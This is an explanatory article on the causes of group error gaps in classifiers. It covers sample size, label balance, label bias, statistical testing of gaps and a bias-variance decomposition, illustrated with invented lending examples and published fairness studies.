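# Why a classifier makes more errors for one group: sample size, input variability and label balance

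## What a group gap is and which properties of the data can cause it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants into likely repayers and likely defaulters, or chest X-rays into diseased and healthy. A learning algorithm computes the sorting rule from past cases with known answers. Each past case makes one record, which contains the inputs (such as income, years in the current job, or the pixels of an X-ray) and the label, which is the recorded answer. In most work on this subject, the label is either positive or negative. The records used to compute the rule form the training set. Developers keep other records aside as a test set, run the finished classifier on their inputs, and compare its predictions with the labels.

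A group is any part of the population that someone has reason to compare with another part, such as women with men, or citizens with non-citizens. A group gap is the difference between two groups in an error rate or in accuracy. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, write it as |γ₀ − γ₁|, where γ₀ and γ₁ are the same error measure computed in group 0 and group 1. They call it the level of discrimination, but grant that in some fields such a difference may not be discriminatory, so "group gap" is the more neutral name.

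### One classifier, several gaps

In this invented example, a lender has 10,000 training records, 8,000 from a larger group and 2,000 from a smaller one. A positive label means the borrower repaid. In the larger group 4,000 people repaid (a positive rate of 50%), and in the smaller group 600 did (30%). The lender trains a classifier, approves everyone it predicts will repay, and tests it on 1,000 new records with the same proportions.

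| Invented test set | Larger group (800) | Smaller group (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, predicted to repay (true positive) | 340 | 42 |
| Repaid, predicted to default (false negative) | 60 | 18 |
| Defaulted, predicted to repay (false positive) | 60 | 14 |
| Defaulted, predicted to default (true negative) | 340 | 126 |

Four common measures come straight out of these counts, and each has its own gap.

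- Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the label. It is 680/800 = 85% in the larger group and 168/200 = 84% in the smaller, a gap of 1 percentage point.
- The true positive rate is the share of actual repayers whom the classifier predicts to repay: 340/400 = 85% against 42/60 = 70%, a gap of 15 points.
- The false positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom the classifier predicts to repay: 60/400 = 15% against 14/140 = 10%. The gap is 5 points, and this time the smaller group has the lower error rate.
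- The positive predictive value is the share of predicted repayers who do repay: 340/400 = 85% against 42/56 = 75%, a gap of 10 points.

A team that checked only accuracy would find nothing to worry about. Yet the lender turns away 30% of the good borrowers in the smaller group and 15% of those in the larger. Accuracy hides this because it averages over repayers and defaulters in whatever proportion they occur. Most people in the smaller group defaulted, the classifier is right about 90% of those, and that success covers for its poor record on the people who repaid. (The textbook chapter *Classification* has an extreme case: a program that always predicts "no fatal traffic accident" is highly accurate and worthless.)

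Researchers have turned such measures into fairness criteria. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalized odds, which requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in every group. It also defines a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. The rationale for equal opportunity is that the positive label often marks people with a claim to the benefit, so people who would repay a loan, for example, should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group.

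Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, regardless of the label. The invented lender fails because it approves 50% of the larger group and 28% of the smaller. Hardt and colleagues had two objections to this criterion. It lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups have different positive rates. In the invented test set, a lender that made no mistakes would approve 50% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller. To reach 50% in the smaller group, it would have to approve 100 people, of whom at most 60 would repay.

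Two people can measure the same classifier correctly and still disagree about whether it is unfair. A rejected applicant who would have repaid has reason to look at the true positive rate, while a loan officer who wants a prediction to mean the same thing for everybody has reason to look at the positive predictive value. A similar conflict arose in Amsterdam, where the city built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Here the positive label, "investigation-worthy", is bad for the applicant. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58% of Dutch ones. Among people who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 43.88% of the non-Dutch and 25.86% of the Dutch. The non-Dutch fared worse on both measures, but the Dutch fared worse on the share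 of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, which was 39.60% for the Dutch and 33.33% for the non-Dutch.

The counts were correct. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data had the positive label, against about 47% of the Dutch. When positive rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy all the usual fairness criteria at once. City officials had to choose, and they decided to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged (17.68% against 13.70% in the original model).

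People disagree about whether unequal error rates are a fault. If groups have different positive rates, even the best possible classifier will generally have unequal error rates, and forcing them to be equal makes the classifier worse for at least one group than it could have been. *Classification* replies that error rates show who is harmed by the mistakes, and that publishing them gives developers a reason to collect better data. Both the objection and the reply seem right, so it makes sense to find the cause of a gap before deciding whether it is a fault.

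### Why deleting the group column does not prevent a gap

Hardt and colleagues consider it ineffective to leave group membership out of the inputs, an approach they call "fairness through unawareness", because other inputs usually contain the same information. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, from which a program can predict group membership. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) removed gender and race from Adult, a benchmark data set for predicting income, and pointed out that the marital status column still had the categories "husband" and "wife". Most proxies are less obvious. In an example from *Classification*, one visit to pinterest.com was only weak evidence that an American internet user was a woman. A whole browsing history contains many such clues, which together give stronger evidence.

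A short formula makes the mechanism clearer. Write X for the inputs, Y for the label and A for the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, split the chance of a positive label at a given input x as follows:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | x, A = a) · P(A = a | x)

The overall chance of a positive label at a given input is the average of each group's chance at that input, weighted by how likely a person with that input is to belong to each group. If the inputs reveal the group, the weight is near 1 for one group and near 0 for the other, and a flexible enough classifier can apply a separate rule to each group without having the group column. If the inputs carry no information about the group, the weights are the group shares, 0.8 and 0.2 for the invented lender, so the average is closer to the larger group's chance for everyone.

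That blend can produce a gap even when no other column is a proxy for group. Suppose that at a certain low income, equally common in both groups, 40% of the larger group repay and 65% of the smaller group do. The blended chance of repayment is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 65% = 45%, which is under one half, so the most accurate single rule is to refuse everyone at that income. That rule is wrong about 40% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller group. With the group column, the classifier could have approved the smaller group's applicants at that income and been wrong about 35% of them, so removing the column nearly doubled their error rate. Similarly, in medicine, the right drug sometimes depends on ancestry, and a rule that ignores ancestry can harm the patient.

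### The data as a joint distribution

We can look for causes systematically by describing the data as a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of input, label and group. The training set is a sample from this distribution. If we ignore the inputs, the invented training set has four cells, one for each combination of label and group.

| Invented training set | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
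|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Smaller group | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 4,600 | 5,400 | 10,000 |

The totals along the edges are the marginals, which describe one variable at a time. Each of the four cells also has its own distribution of inputs (income, age and employment history), and these distributions can differ in center and spread.

One suspected cause of a gap is the group share, the marginal P(A), which is 20% for the smaller group here. That group's share of the positive records is lower, at 600 of 4,600 (13%), and those 600 records matter most for its true positive rate. The number of records is a separate suspected cause, because a group can make up 20% of a dataset of 10,000 records or of a million.

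Input variability is a property of P(X | A), the distribution of inputs within each group. If the smaller group's incomes range from very low to very high, 2,000 records cover that range thinly. The positive rate is P(Y = 1 | A), the share of each group with a positive label.

Finally, groups can differ in how inputs and labels combine, P(Y | X, A), a difference called joint input-label imbalance. Suppose that in each of two other groups, half the people have permanent jobs and half repay. In one group, nearly all the repayers have permanent jobs, while in the other, people with temporary contracts repay just as often as people with permanent ones. Tables of job type by group and repayment by group would show no difference, yet a rule that relies on job type would work well for the first group and be useless for the second.

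Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, used artificial data to vary these properties one at a time. In their teacher-mixture model, each group is a cloud of points with its own size and spread, and a "teacher" rule, which may differ between groups, assigns the labels. They list six possible sources of a gap: group share, spread, label frequencies, the correlation between group and label, the similarity of the two labelling rules, and the number of records relative to the number of input variables. They acknowledge that the model is simple and omits most of the dependencies between real inputs. Experiments with the model can show that a property can produce a gap, but not how often it does so in practice.

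They also state that, without countermeasures, unequal representation of the groups will "inevitably" lead to a biased model, which is too strong as a general claim. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, point out that if the same dividing line between positive and negative cases is best for both groups, what the algorithm learns from the large group also works for the small one. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, show that with unlimited data, changing the group share moves the best common rule only at inputs where the two groups have different chances of a positive label. The low-income applicants above are such a case. With equal group shares, the blended chance would be 52.5% instead of 45%, and the lender would approve everyone at that income.

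### Positive rate, label bias and irreducible error

*On the Cause of Unfairness* (Yao and Liu, 2023) quotes a list of causes from practitioners at Meta that includes too little training data, missing inputs, a badly chosen prediction target and errors in measuring the inputs. Of these, only the shortage of data would be visible in the four-cell table of counts.

The smaller group's 30% share of positives may be accurate. Or possibly 800 of the 2,000 borrowers repaid, and the lender's software logged 200 of them as defaulters because their cash payments were posted late. The table would still list 600 repayments and 1,400 defaults, but the group's actual share of positives would be 40%. This second case is an example of label bias, which means that the recorded labels are systematically wrong for one group.

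Petersen and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for the true outcome and the observed label. They conclude that if the same systematic errors are in the test set, the test cannot reveal them. A classifier that turned away exactly those 200 people would be scored as correct on all of them. With random labelling mistakes, the algorithm may still find the right dividing line, but the test makes the classifier look worse than it is.

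The choice of what to predict can also introduce label bias. Petersen and colleagues cite Obermeyer and others on a commercial program meant to predict patients' need for health care. Its developers used past health-care costs as the label. Costs also depend on access to care, which differed between racial groups, so the program's predictions of need were severely biased.

The harm done by wrong labels also depends on the inputs. Jones and Glocker trained disease classifiers on medical image collections in which they had relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, then tested them on clean labels. Where the images gave little indication of the group, accuracy did not fall significantly. Jones and Glocker's explanation is that the classifier used one rule for both groups, and the correctly labelled group's data kept that rule roughly right. Where the images did reveal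 the group, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, and it fell further when the group was easier to recognise.

Jones and Glocker argue that the data alone cannot settle whether a difference in positive rates is true, since for any training set one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit it equally well. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) works through the possibilities for chest X-rays and biological sex.

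In that paper's examples, more men than women in the data may have the disease, because of physiology or access to care. Doctors may diagnose one group later, so that the disease looks more severe in that group's images, or hospitals may follow different labelling policies for different groups. Only someone who knows how the records were made can tell which applies. In Amsterdam, the 60% and 47% came from labels based on past investigations, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The two numbers may therefore reflect the applicants themselves, the caseworkers' judgments, or both.

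Irreducible error remains even when every label is correct and the training set is unlimited. Suppose that 70% of the people with a certain set of recorded inputs repay. The best possible prediction is that they will repay, and it is wrong 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this error noise and treat it as the effect of variables that nobody recorded. The positive rate sets only an upper limit on it. A lender that predicted default for everyone in the invented smaller group would misclassify 30% of them, and the inputs determine how far below 30% the best classifier's error can fall.

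One group can have more irreducible error than another. Petersen and colleagues discuss a study by Larrazabal and others of programs that detect chest diseases on X-rays. For some diseases, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the programs did worse on women than on men even when trained only on women. This may be because breast tissue covers part of the chest in a frontal X-ray, so the image contains less information about the lungs. If so, training on more frontal X-rays of women would not remove this part of the gap, but a different kind of measurement might.

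## Checking that the gap is not an accident of a small test set

A test set is a sample, so the gap measured on it is an estimate. If the invented lender had tested the same classifier on a different 1,000 people, every rate would have come out a little differently. Before anyone looks for the cause of a gap, they should work out how much of it chance could have produced. (The number of training records affects how large the true gap is, while the number of test records affects only how well anyone can measure it.)

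### An interval around one gap

In a second invented case, a lender has 2,000 test records, 1,600 from the larger group and 400 from the smaller. In each group 20% repaid, so there are 320 repayers in the larger group and 80 in the smaller. The classifier correctly identifies 304 of the 320 (95%) and 72 of the 80 (90%), so the gap in the true positive rate is 5 percentage points.

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For a rate p measured on n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.2 points for the larger group and 3.4 for the smaller. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

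√(0.95 × 0.05/320 + 0.90 × 0.10/80) = √(0.00015 + 0.00113) ≈ 0.036

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which gives 5 points plus or minus 7, or −2 to 12. If the lender repeated this with many test sets, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval contains zero, so the data are compatible with no gap. They are equally compatible with a gap of 10 points, so a result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that the classifier is fair.

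The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when the smaller group's rate is based on only 8 missed repayers. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this kind only if every count in the comparison is at least 30, and otherwise switches to a Bayesian calculation. Another option is the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and is asymmetric near those limits. Wilson intervals and the similar Jeffreys intervals did best on yes-or-no data in the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). The Wilson intervals for the invented lender are 92% to 97% for the larger group and 81% to 95% for the smaller. Newcombe's method, a standard way of combining them, puts the gap between −1 and 14 points.

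Many audits skip these checks and compare the gap with a fixed limit, such as 5 or 10 points. Ferrara and colleagues tried a 10-point limit on the difference in favourable predictions, randomly splitting the same data into training and test records 20 times. In COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, the difference for one small group exceeded the limit in roughly half of the splits, but their own test never flagged it. In Adult, the income data set, the limit missed a difference for a large group that was under 10 points but clearly not zero.

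Verdicts near a limit can also change with the numerical settings used to run the model. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) ran the same trained models under different settings, and 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the limit of 0.05 changed. None of the 43 verdicts whose interval excluded the limit changed.

### Why the smaller group's positives set the precision

The smaller group contributes 88% of the sum under the square root. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) state this as a general rule in *KAISEN*: the effective sample size for a gap in true positive rates is the number of positive cases in the smaller group. The table shows how the results would differ between test sets for the invented lender, with true rates of 95% and 90%.

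| Invented test set | Repayers in the smaller group | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 larger, 400 smaller | 80 | ±7.0 points |
| 100,000 larger, 400 smaller | 80 | ±6.6 points |
| 1,600 larger, 800 smaller | 160 | ±5.2 points |
| 6,400 larger, 1,600 smaller | 320 | ±3.5 points |
| 76,800 larger, 19,200 smaller | 3,840 | ±1.0 points |

Adding 98,400 records from the larger group barely helps, and adding 400 from the smaller group helps a lot.

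The size of a test set also determines its power, the chance that it detects a real gap. With 2,000 records and a true gap of 5 points, the interval would exclude zero only about 29% of the time. To detect that gap four times in five, the lender needs about 8,000 records in the same proportions, or about 4,300 if it can choose whom to test and draws half the records from each group. With the original 2,000 records, the gap would have to be about 12 points for the lender to detect it four times in five.

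Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated the same rates and proportions 10,000 times for each size of test set. For a 95% chance that the estimated gap would fall between 4 and 6 points, they needed at least 96,000 labelled records, in line with the last row of the table. The test sets in their six real data sets were much smaller, ranging from 40 to 13,730 records. When they drew samples of 50, 100 or 200 labelled records from four of these data sets, many estimates were two or three times the true gap, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign, so a team could easily adjust the classifier in the wrong direction.

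A test set can also contain fewer independent records than its size suggests. *Same Model, Different People* compares hospital readmission predictions by race, with true positive rates calculated from 43 readmissions among 38 patients in one group and 31 among 24 in the other. Visits by the same patient tend to be similar, so a formula that treats them as independent gives a confidence interval that is too narrow. The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which recomputes the gap on many new test sets drawn at random, with replacement, from the existing one. Here it should draw patients, with all their visits, rather than individual visits.

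In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) audited a model that predicted whether young offenders in Catalonia would reoffend. The test set was 20% of the 4,652 records, or about 930. They examined the 41 groups with at least 100 test records, defined by sex, age, area of origin and province, alone and in combination. The bootstrap intervals were so wide that reliable statements about fairness or unfairness were, in their words, "near-impossible". A group of 100 with the average reoffending rate of 34% has 34 positives, so a true positive rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

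Their second case used a national health register to predict depression, with at least 2,000 people in each test group. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC ranged from 0.6 to 0.75 across groups, and the test groups were large enough for them to conclude that some of these differences were real.

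### What unlabelled records can add

Labels are often hard to get. A lender has to wait years to learn who repays, but it can run its classifier on thousands of current applicants today. Ji and colleagues use such unlabelled records to estimate the gap more precisely. Their method relies on the classifier's scores, which are its estimates of the chance of a positive label.

1. For each group, fit a curve to the few labelled records that converts the classifier's score into the actual chance of a positive label. The curve has three parameters. The method assumes that the groups' parameters come from a common distribution, so a small group's curve leans on what the other groups show.
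2. Apply the curve to each unlabelled record to get the chance that the classifier's prediction is right. A record predicted positive with a corrected score of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a correct prediction.
3. Combine these fractions with the results on the labelled records and compute the gap.
4. Repeat with 800 different curves, each drawn in proportion to how plausible it is given the labels. The spread of the 800 gaps gives the interval.

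The new method improves most on the ordinary estimate when few records are labelled. For a small neural network on Adult with 200 labelled records, the ordinary estimate of the gap in true positive rates between men and women was off by 16.3 points on average, while the new method's estimate was off by 4.3. For the gap in accuracy, with 10 labelled records, the errors were 19.7 and 5.1 points.

With 1,000 labelled records, the new method's advantage on accuracy was nearly gone (1.9 against 1.6), and for another type of classifier, a random forest, it did slightly worse (2.0 against 1.6). This is because a three-parameter curve never fits exactly, and more labels reduce random error but not the misfit. The misfit also affects the intervals. For race in Adult, the nominal 95% interval contained the true gap 99.9% of the time with 10 labels and 92.3% with 100. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that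 the intervals become overconfident as labels accumulate.

Another weakness is that the comparison treats the gap on the full test set as the true gap, and for the German credit data that set has only 334 records. A sample of 200 contains most of them, so the errors reported at that size are weak evidence of how well either method would do on the wider population. The method looks most useful with a few dozen to a few hundred labels, and as a supplement to the labelled-only interval.

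### Many groups and many measures

A team that compares ten groups with the rest of the population on four measures runs 40 tests. If the classifier treats everyone equally and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team should expect two false alarms. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%.

Summaries across groups have the same problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that several common summaries of the differences between groups are too high on average, because they count random variation as disparity. If ten groups each had 80 positives and an underlying true positive rate of exactly 90%, the best and worst measured rates would typically differ by about 10 points.

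The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result counts only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large when the true rates are equal, is below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm under 5%. The guarantee also holds for overlapping groups, although *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes the correction as suited to independent groups and calls for more care with overlapping ones. When groups overlap, the correction is stricter than necessary. To detect the invented 5-point gap four times in five at this threshold, the lender would need about 17,000 test records, instead of 8,000 without the correction.

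For the first invented lender, the gap was 1 point in accuracy (interval −5 to 7), 5 points in the false positive rate (−1 to 11), 10 points in the positive predictive value (−2 to 22) and 15 points in the true positive rate (3 to 27). Only the last interval excludes zero. The gap in the true positive rate has a p-value of about 0.004 in an ordinary two-sample test, which is below the corrected threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. It therefore remains significant after the correction, but its size is still very uncertain.

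Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that the right protection against chance findings depends on the purpose of the audit. Certifying that a classifier is acceptable for every group requires bounds that hold for all groups at once, because one false certificate can do harm. An auditor who flags groups for further investigation can tolerate a few false flags, and so only needs to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong.

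They applied the second standard to the COMPAS risk scores, looking for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average, and set the false discovery rate at 10%. Among 6,781 defendants, divided by race, sex and age, the method flagged nearly every group under 25, which a comparison by race alone would have missed.

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the team counts every test it ran. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results, in their paper on *meval*, a toolbox for analysing medical imaging models. If a team wants to explore, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the test data, finding suspicious groups in one part and testing them in the other. The same split works when an algorithm proposes the groups.

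### Measures that move with the mix of records

Some gaps are real even though the classifier handles both groups' cases equally well, because the groups have different shares of positive cases. For example, an invented loan classifier has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, but 50% of the larger group repay and 30% of the smaller. The positive predictive value is then 82% in the larger group and 66% in the smaller, a gap of 16 points. The share approved is 55% compared with 41%, and accuracy is 85% compared with 83%. These gaps would remain in a larger test set.

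If repayers have the same distribution of inputs in both groups, and so do defaulters, any model that does not use group membership has the same true and false positive rates for both groups, whatever their positive rates are (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

Sutariya and Petersen met a similar pattern in a classifier of skin lesions. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently because the groups had different positive rates, and there were no significant differences in AUROC. On chest X-rays, they found a significant difference between racial groups in how often the model recognised a diseased image as diseased, but again none in AUROC. The model ranked images about equally well in each group, and the single cut-off fell at a different point in each group's ranking.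 (They had sampled only about 35 images per group and label, so a modest difference in AUROC could have gone unnoticed.)

Imbalance also changes how fairness measures behave in small samples. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) generated all 553,270,671 possible tables of results for 56 records in two groups. They computed six gaps for each table and compared the distributions of those gaps across different group shares and overall positive rates.

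When positives are rare, the gap in true positive rates can take only a few values. It is often undefined because one group has no positives, and it is more likely to be exactly zero. The gap in false positive rates behaves the same way when negatives are rare. Gaps in predictive values are the least stable, and they tend to favour one group when the groups differ in size. Differences in group size affect the gap in true positive rates less, mainly by making it undefined more often.

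They checked this on samples of 1,100 records from Adult, with the positive rate set between 1% and 99%. At 1%, a test set of a third of the records has about four positives, two women and two men, so each group's true positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One of their classifiers, which labels each person according to the most similar training records, scored exactly at chance level in all 50 repetitions at 1%, as a classifier does if it never predicts a positive. Such a classifier misses every positive in both groups, so its gap in true positive rates is zero.

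Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that gaps in accuracy and in the share of positive predictions are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. These measures are numerically stable, but that doesn't make them the right ones to use, as the first lender's accuracy showed. The analysis also treats all tables as equally likely, including those of very bad classifiers, and they concede that using 56 records may exaggerate how often results are undefined or zero. It is better to choose the measure that matches the harm and then collect enough positives or negatives to estimate it.

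### What a report of a gap must state

A usable report of the second invented lender's gap might read:

The classifier identified 304 of 320 repayers in the larger group (95%, interval 92% to 97%) and 72 of 80 in the smaller group (90%, interval 81% to 95%). The gap is 5 points, with a 95% interval of −1 to 14 points (Wilson intervals, combined by Newcombe's method). Because this interval includes zero, the gap could be due to chance. We chose the two groups and the single measure in advance, and each record comes from a different person. With a test set this size, we would detect a true gap of 12 points four times in five.

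Readers can recompute everything from the counts, and the last sentence distinguishes a clean result from a test too small to find anything. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit's printed output looks identical in both cases.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues prefer an interval for each group to an interval or test on the difference, and leave the judgement to someone who knows the field. The report should include both the group intervals and an interval for the difference, because readers tend to conclude that there is no gap when the group intervals overlap, and that can be wrong. For example, if the classifier is correct on 340 of 400 cases in one group and 90 of 120 in the other, the group intervals are 81% to 88% and 67% to 82%. These overlap, but the interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 1 to 19 points, which excludes zero.

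The report also needs each group's positive rate and the cut-off that turns scores into decisions, since either can produce a gap even when the classifier ranks people equally well in every group. If the team tested more than one measure or group, it should list them all, with the correction it used for multiple comparisons. Ferrara and colleagues ask for this because an auditor who can choose among many measures can pick the one that hides the problem.

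## Dividing the gap into irreducible error, variance and model bias

Once the lender has confirmed the gap, it could collect more records from the smaller group, train a different type of model, or pay for new inputs such as rent payment histories. Each of these reduces a different kind of error, so the wrong choice may leave the gap unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the gap into irreducible error, variance and model bias before choosing a response.

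### The three kinds of error for one applicant

For the applicant whose recorded inputs go with a 70% chance of repayment, the optimal prediction is the more likely label, "repay". The main prediction is the one the learning algorithm produces most often across different training sets. If the lender drew 100 training sets of 10,000 records from the same population and trained a classifier on each, the classifiers would disagree about some applicants. The main prediction for each applicant would be the majority vote.

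Chen and colleagues took their definitions from Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*:

- Irreducible error (N) is the chance that the label differs from the optimal prediction, 30% here.
- Model bias (B) is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, and 0 if they agree.
- Variance (V) is the share of classifiers that disagree with the main prediction.

If a team measures error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the three simply add up. With yes-or-no decisions, where every mistake counts as 1 (zero-one loss), two of them need a multiplier:

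expected error = cₙ·N + B + cᵥ·V

The multiplier cᵥ is +1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 if it isn't. The multiplier cₙ is 2P − 1, where P is the share of classifiers that make the optimal prediction.

| Classifiers predicting "repay" (invented) | Main prediction | cₙ·N | B | cᵥ·V | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | repay | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 80 of 100 | repay | +0.18 | 0 | +0.20 | 38% |
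| 40 of 100 | default | −0.06 | 1 | −0.40 | 54% |
| 0 of 100 | default | −0.30 | 1 | 0 | 70% |

In the row with 40 classifiers, those 40 predict "repay" and are wrong 30% of the time, while the other 60 predict "default" and are wrong 70% of the time. The average error is therefore 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 54%.

The minus signs arise because there are only two labels. When most classifiers misclassify an applicant, the ones that disagree with the majority are right, so disagreement lowers the average error. If all 100 classifiers predicted "default", variance would be zero and the error would rise from 54% to 70%. Domingos uses this to explain why unstable methods such as decision trees often do well even with little data. For the same reason, averaging classifiers to reduce variance can raise the error for a group whose applicants the algorithm usually gets wrong.

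### From one applicant to a group gap

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is the sum of the groups' differences in each term:

gap = |(N̄₀ − N̄₁) + (B̄₀ − B̄₁) + (V̄₀ − V̄₁)|

A bar means the average over the people in a group, with the multiplier included. For false positive and false negative rates, the average covers only the people with the relevant label. The formula gives the expected gap over all the training sets the lender might have drawn, so the classifier in use can have a larger or smaller gap. The differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. A classifier with no gap may have high variance in one group that offsets high irreducible error in the other.

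The multiplier on N makes the theorem easy to misread. If one group consisted entirely of applicants like the table's first row and another of applicants like the second, irreducible error would be 30% in both groups and the gap would be 8 points. The theorem attributes −12 of those points to noise and +20 to variance, although the groups are equally unpredictable. Chen and colleagues mention in an appendix that equal noise does not cancel under zero-one loss, but in the main text they state that the noise terms cancel when a team compares two models on the same data. That is correct for squared error, but under zero-one loss the multiplier depends on the model, so the noise terms may not cancel.

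Rearranging the formula avoids the problem:

expected error = N + (1 − 2N) × (share of classifiers that miss the optimal prediction)

For the applicant with 80 correct classifiers, the expected error is 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.38. The 0.30 is the same for every model, and more data or a better model could remove at most the other 0.08.

If two groups differ in irreducible error, a classifier can therefore have the same expected error in both only if it gets new inputs or makes avoidable mistakes. The best possible classifier has no bias and no variance, so its error gap equals the difference in irreducible error. If the irreducible errors are 10% and 14%, no classifier using the existing inputs can have an expected error below 14% in the second group, so equality requires at least 4 extra percentage points of error in the first.

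This floor applies to the overall error, not the false negative rate. The lender can always reduce false negatives by approving more people, but will then accept more defaulters. In the decomposition, that change counts as added model bias because the classifier no longer makes the most accurate predictions.

Groups can differ in irreducible error even when the same inputs give the same chance of a positive label in both. Pfohl and colleagues show that when each group has its own best possible predictor, differences in performance result from how the groups' true risks are distributed. Suppose that in one group half the applicants have a 10% chance of repaying and half have a 90% chance, while in another group the chances are 30% and 70%. Both groups have a 50% repayment rate, but the irreducible error is 10% in the first and 30% in the second.

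Other researchers have since applied the decomposition to deep image classifiers (*Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, 2022) and to training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled records (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*, 2020). In the second setting, the labels that the algorithm guesses add noise of their own.

### Which action reduces which part

| Part of the gap | Evidence for it | What reduces it |
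|---|---|---|
| Variance | Error in the group still falls as its records increase, or retrained classifiers often disagree about its members | More records from the group, a simpler model, or a vote among several classifiers |
| Model bias | A more flexible model levels off at a lower error for the group | A more flexible model or a different type of model |
| Irreducible error | Error levels off at the same point for every type of model, and people with nearly identical inputs have different labels | New inputs |

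Variance depends on the number of records and on how widely a group's inputs vary. Model bias often comes from a model that is too simple. For example, a straight-line rule may fit well where most of the larger group lies but badly where the smaller group lies.

Chen and colleagues use this table of causes to criticise methods that force a classifier to satisfy a fairness criterion. They argue that most of these methods compensate for a difference in noise by adding bias or variance to one group. That makes sense only if the model is already close to the best possible and the team can't measure any more variables. One method randomly changes some predictions after training, which they consider unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring the severity of an illness. Their alternative, collecting more data, takes time and money, and the gap persists in the meantime.

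### The procedure, with a worked example

1. Retrain the classifier on many resampled versions of the training set, and record how often the versions disagree about each person in the test set. The average disagreement in each group estimates its variance.
2. Train on samples of increasing size and measure each group's error at each size. Fit a curve of the form a·n^(−b) + d to each group, where n is the number of training records from that group. The parameter a sets how much error the data can still remove, b sets how fast it falls, and d is the floor where the curve levels off.
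3. Estimate lower and upper bounds on each group's irreducible error. The floor contains irreducible error and model bias together, so whatever remains of it after subtracting the irreducible error is model bias.
4. Divide the test records into clusters of similar people and compare the groups' error rates within each cluster, to find where new inputs or records would help most.

For the invented lender, suppose both groups have a = 3 and b = 0.5, with floors of 10% for the larger group and 14% for the smaller. With 8,000 records, the larger group's error is 10% + 3/√8,000 = 13.35%. With 2,000 records, the smaller group's error is 14% + 3/√2,000 = 20.71%. The gap is about 7.4 percentage points.

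| Records: larger / smaller group (invented) | Error, larger | Error, smaller | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 / 2,000 | 13.4% | 20.7% | 7.4 |
| 14,000 / 2,000 | 12.5% | 20.7% | 8.2 |
| 16,000 / 4,000 | 12.4% | 18.7% | 6.4 |
| 8,000 / 8,000 | 13.4% | 17.4% | 4.0 |
| Unlimited / unlimited | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 |
| 785 / 2,000 | 20.7% | 20.7% | 0.0 |

Of the 7.4 points, 4.0 come from the floors and 3.4 from the smaller group's shortage of records. Collecting 6,000 more records from the smaller group reduces the gap to 4 points. Collecting 6,000 more from the larger group widens it to 8.2, although neither group's error rises. The lender could also close the gap by discarding about 7,200 of the larger group's records, but this would raise that group's error to 20.7% without lowering the smaller group's. The table assumes that records from one group don't reduce the other's error,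 which is often false when one classifier serves both.

### Three case studies

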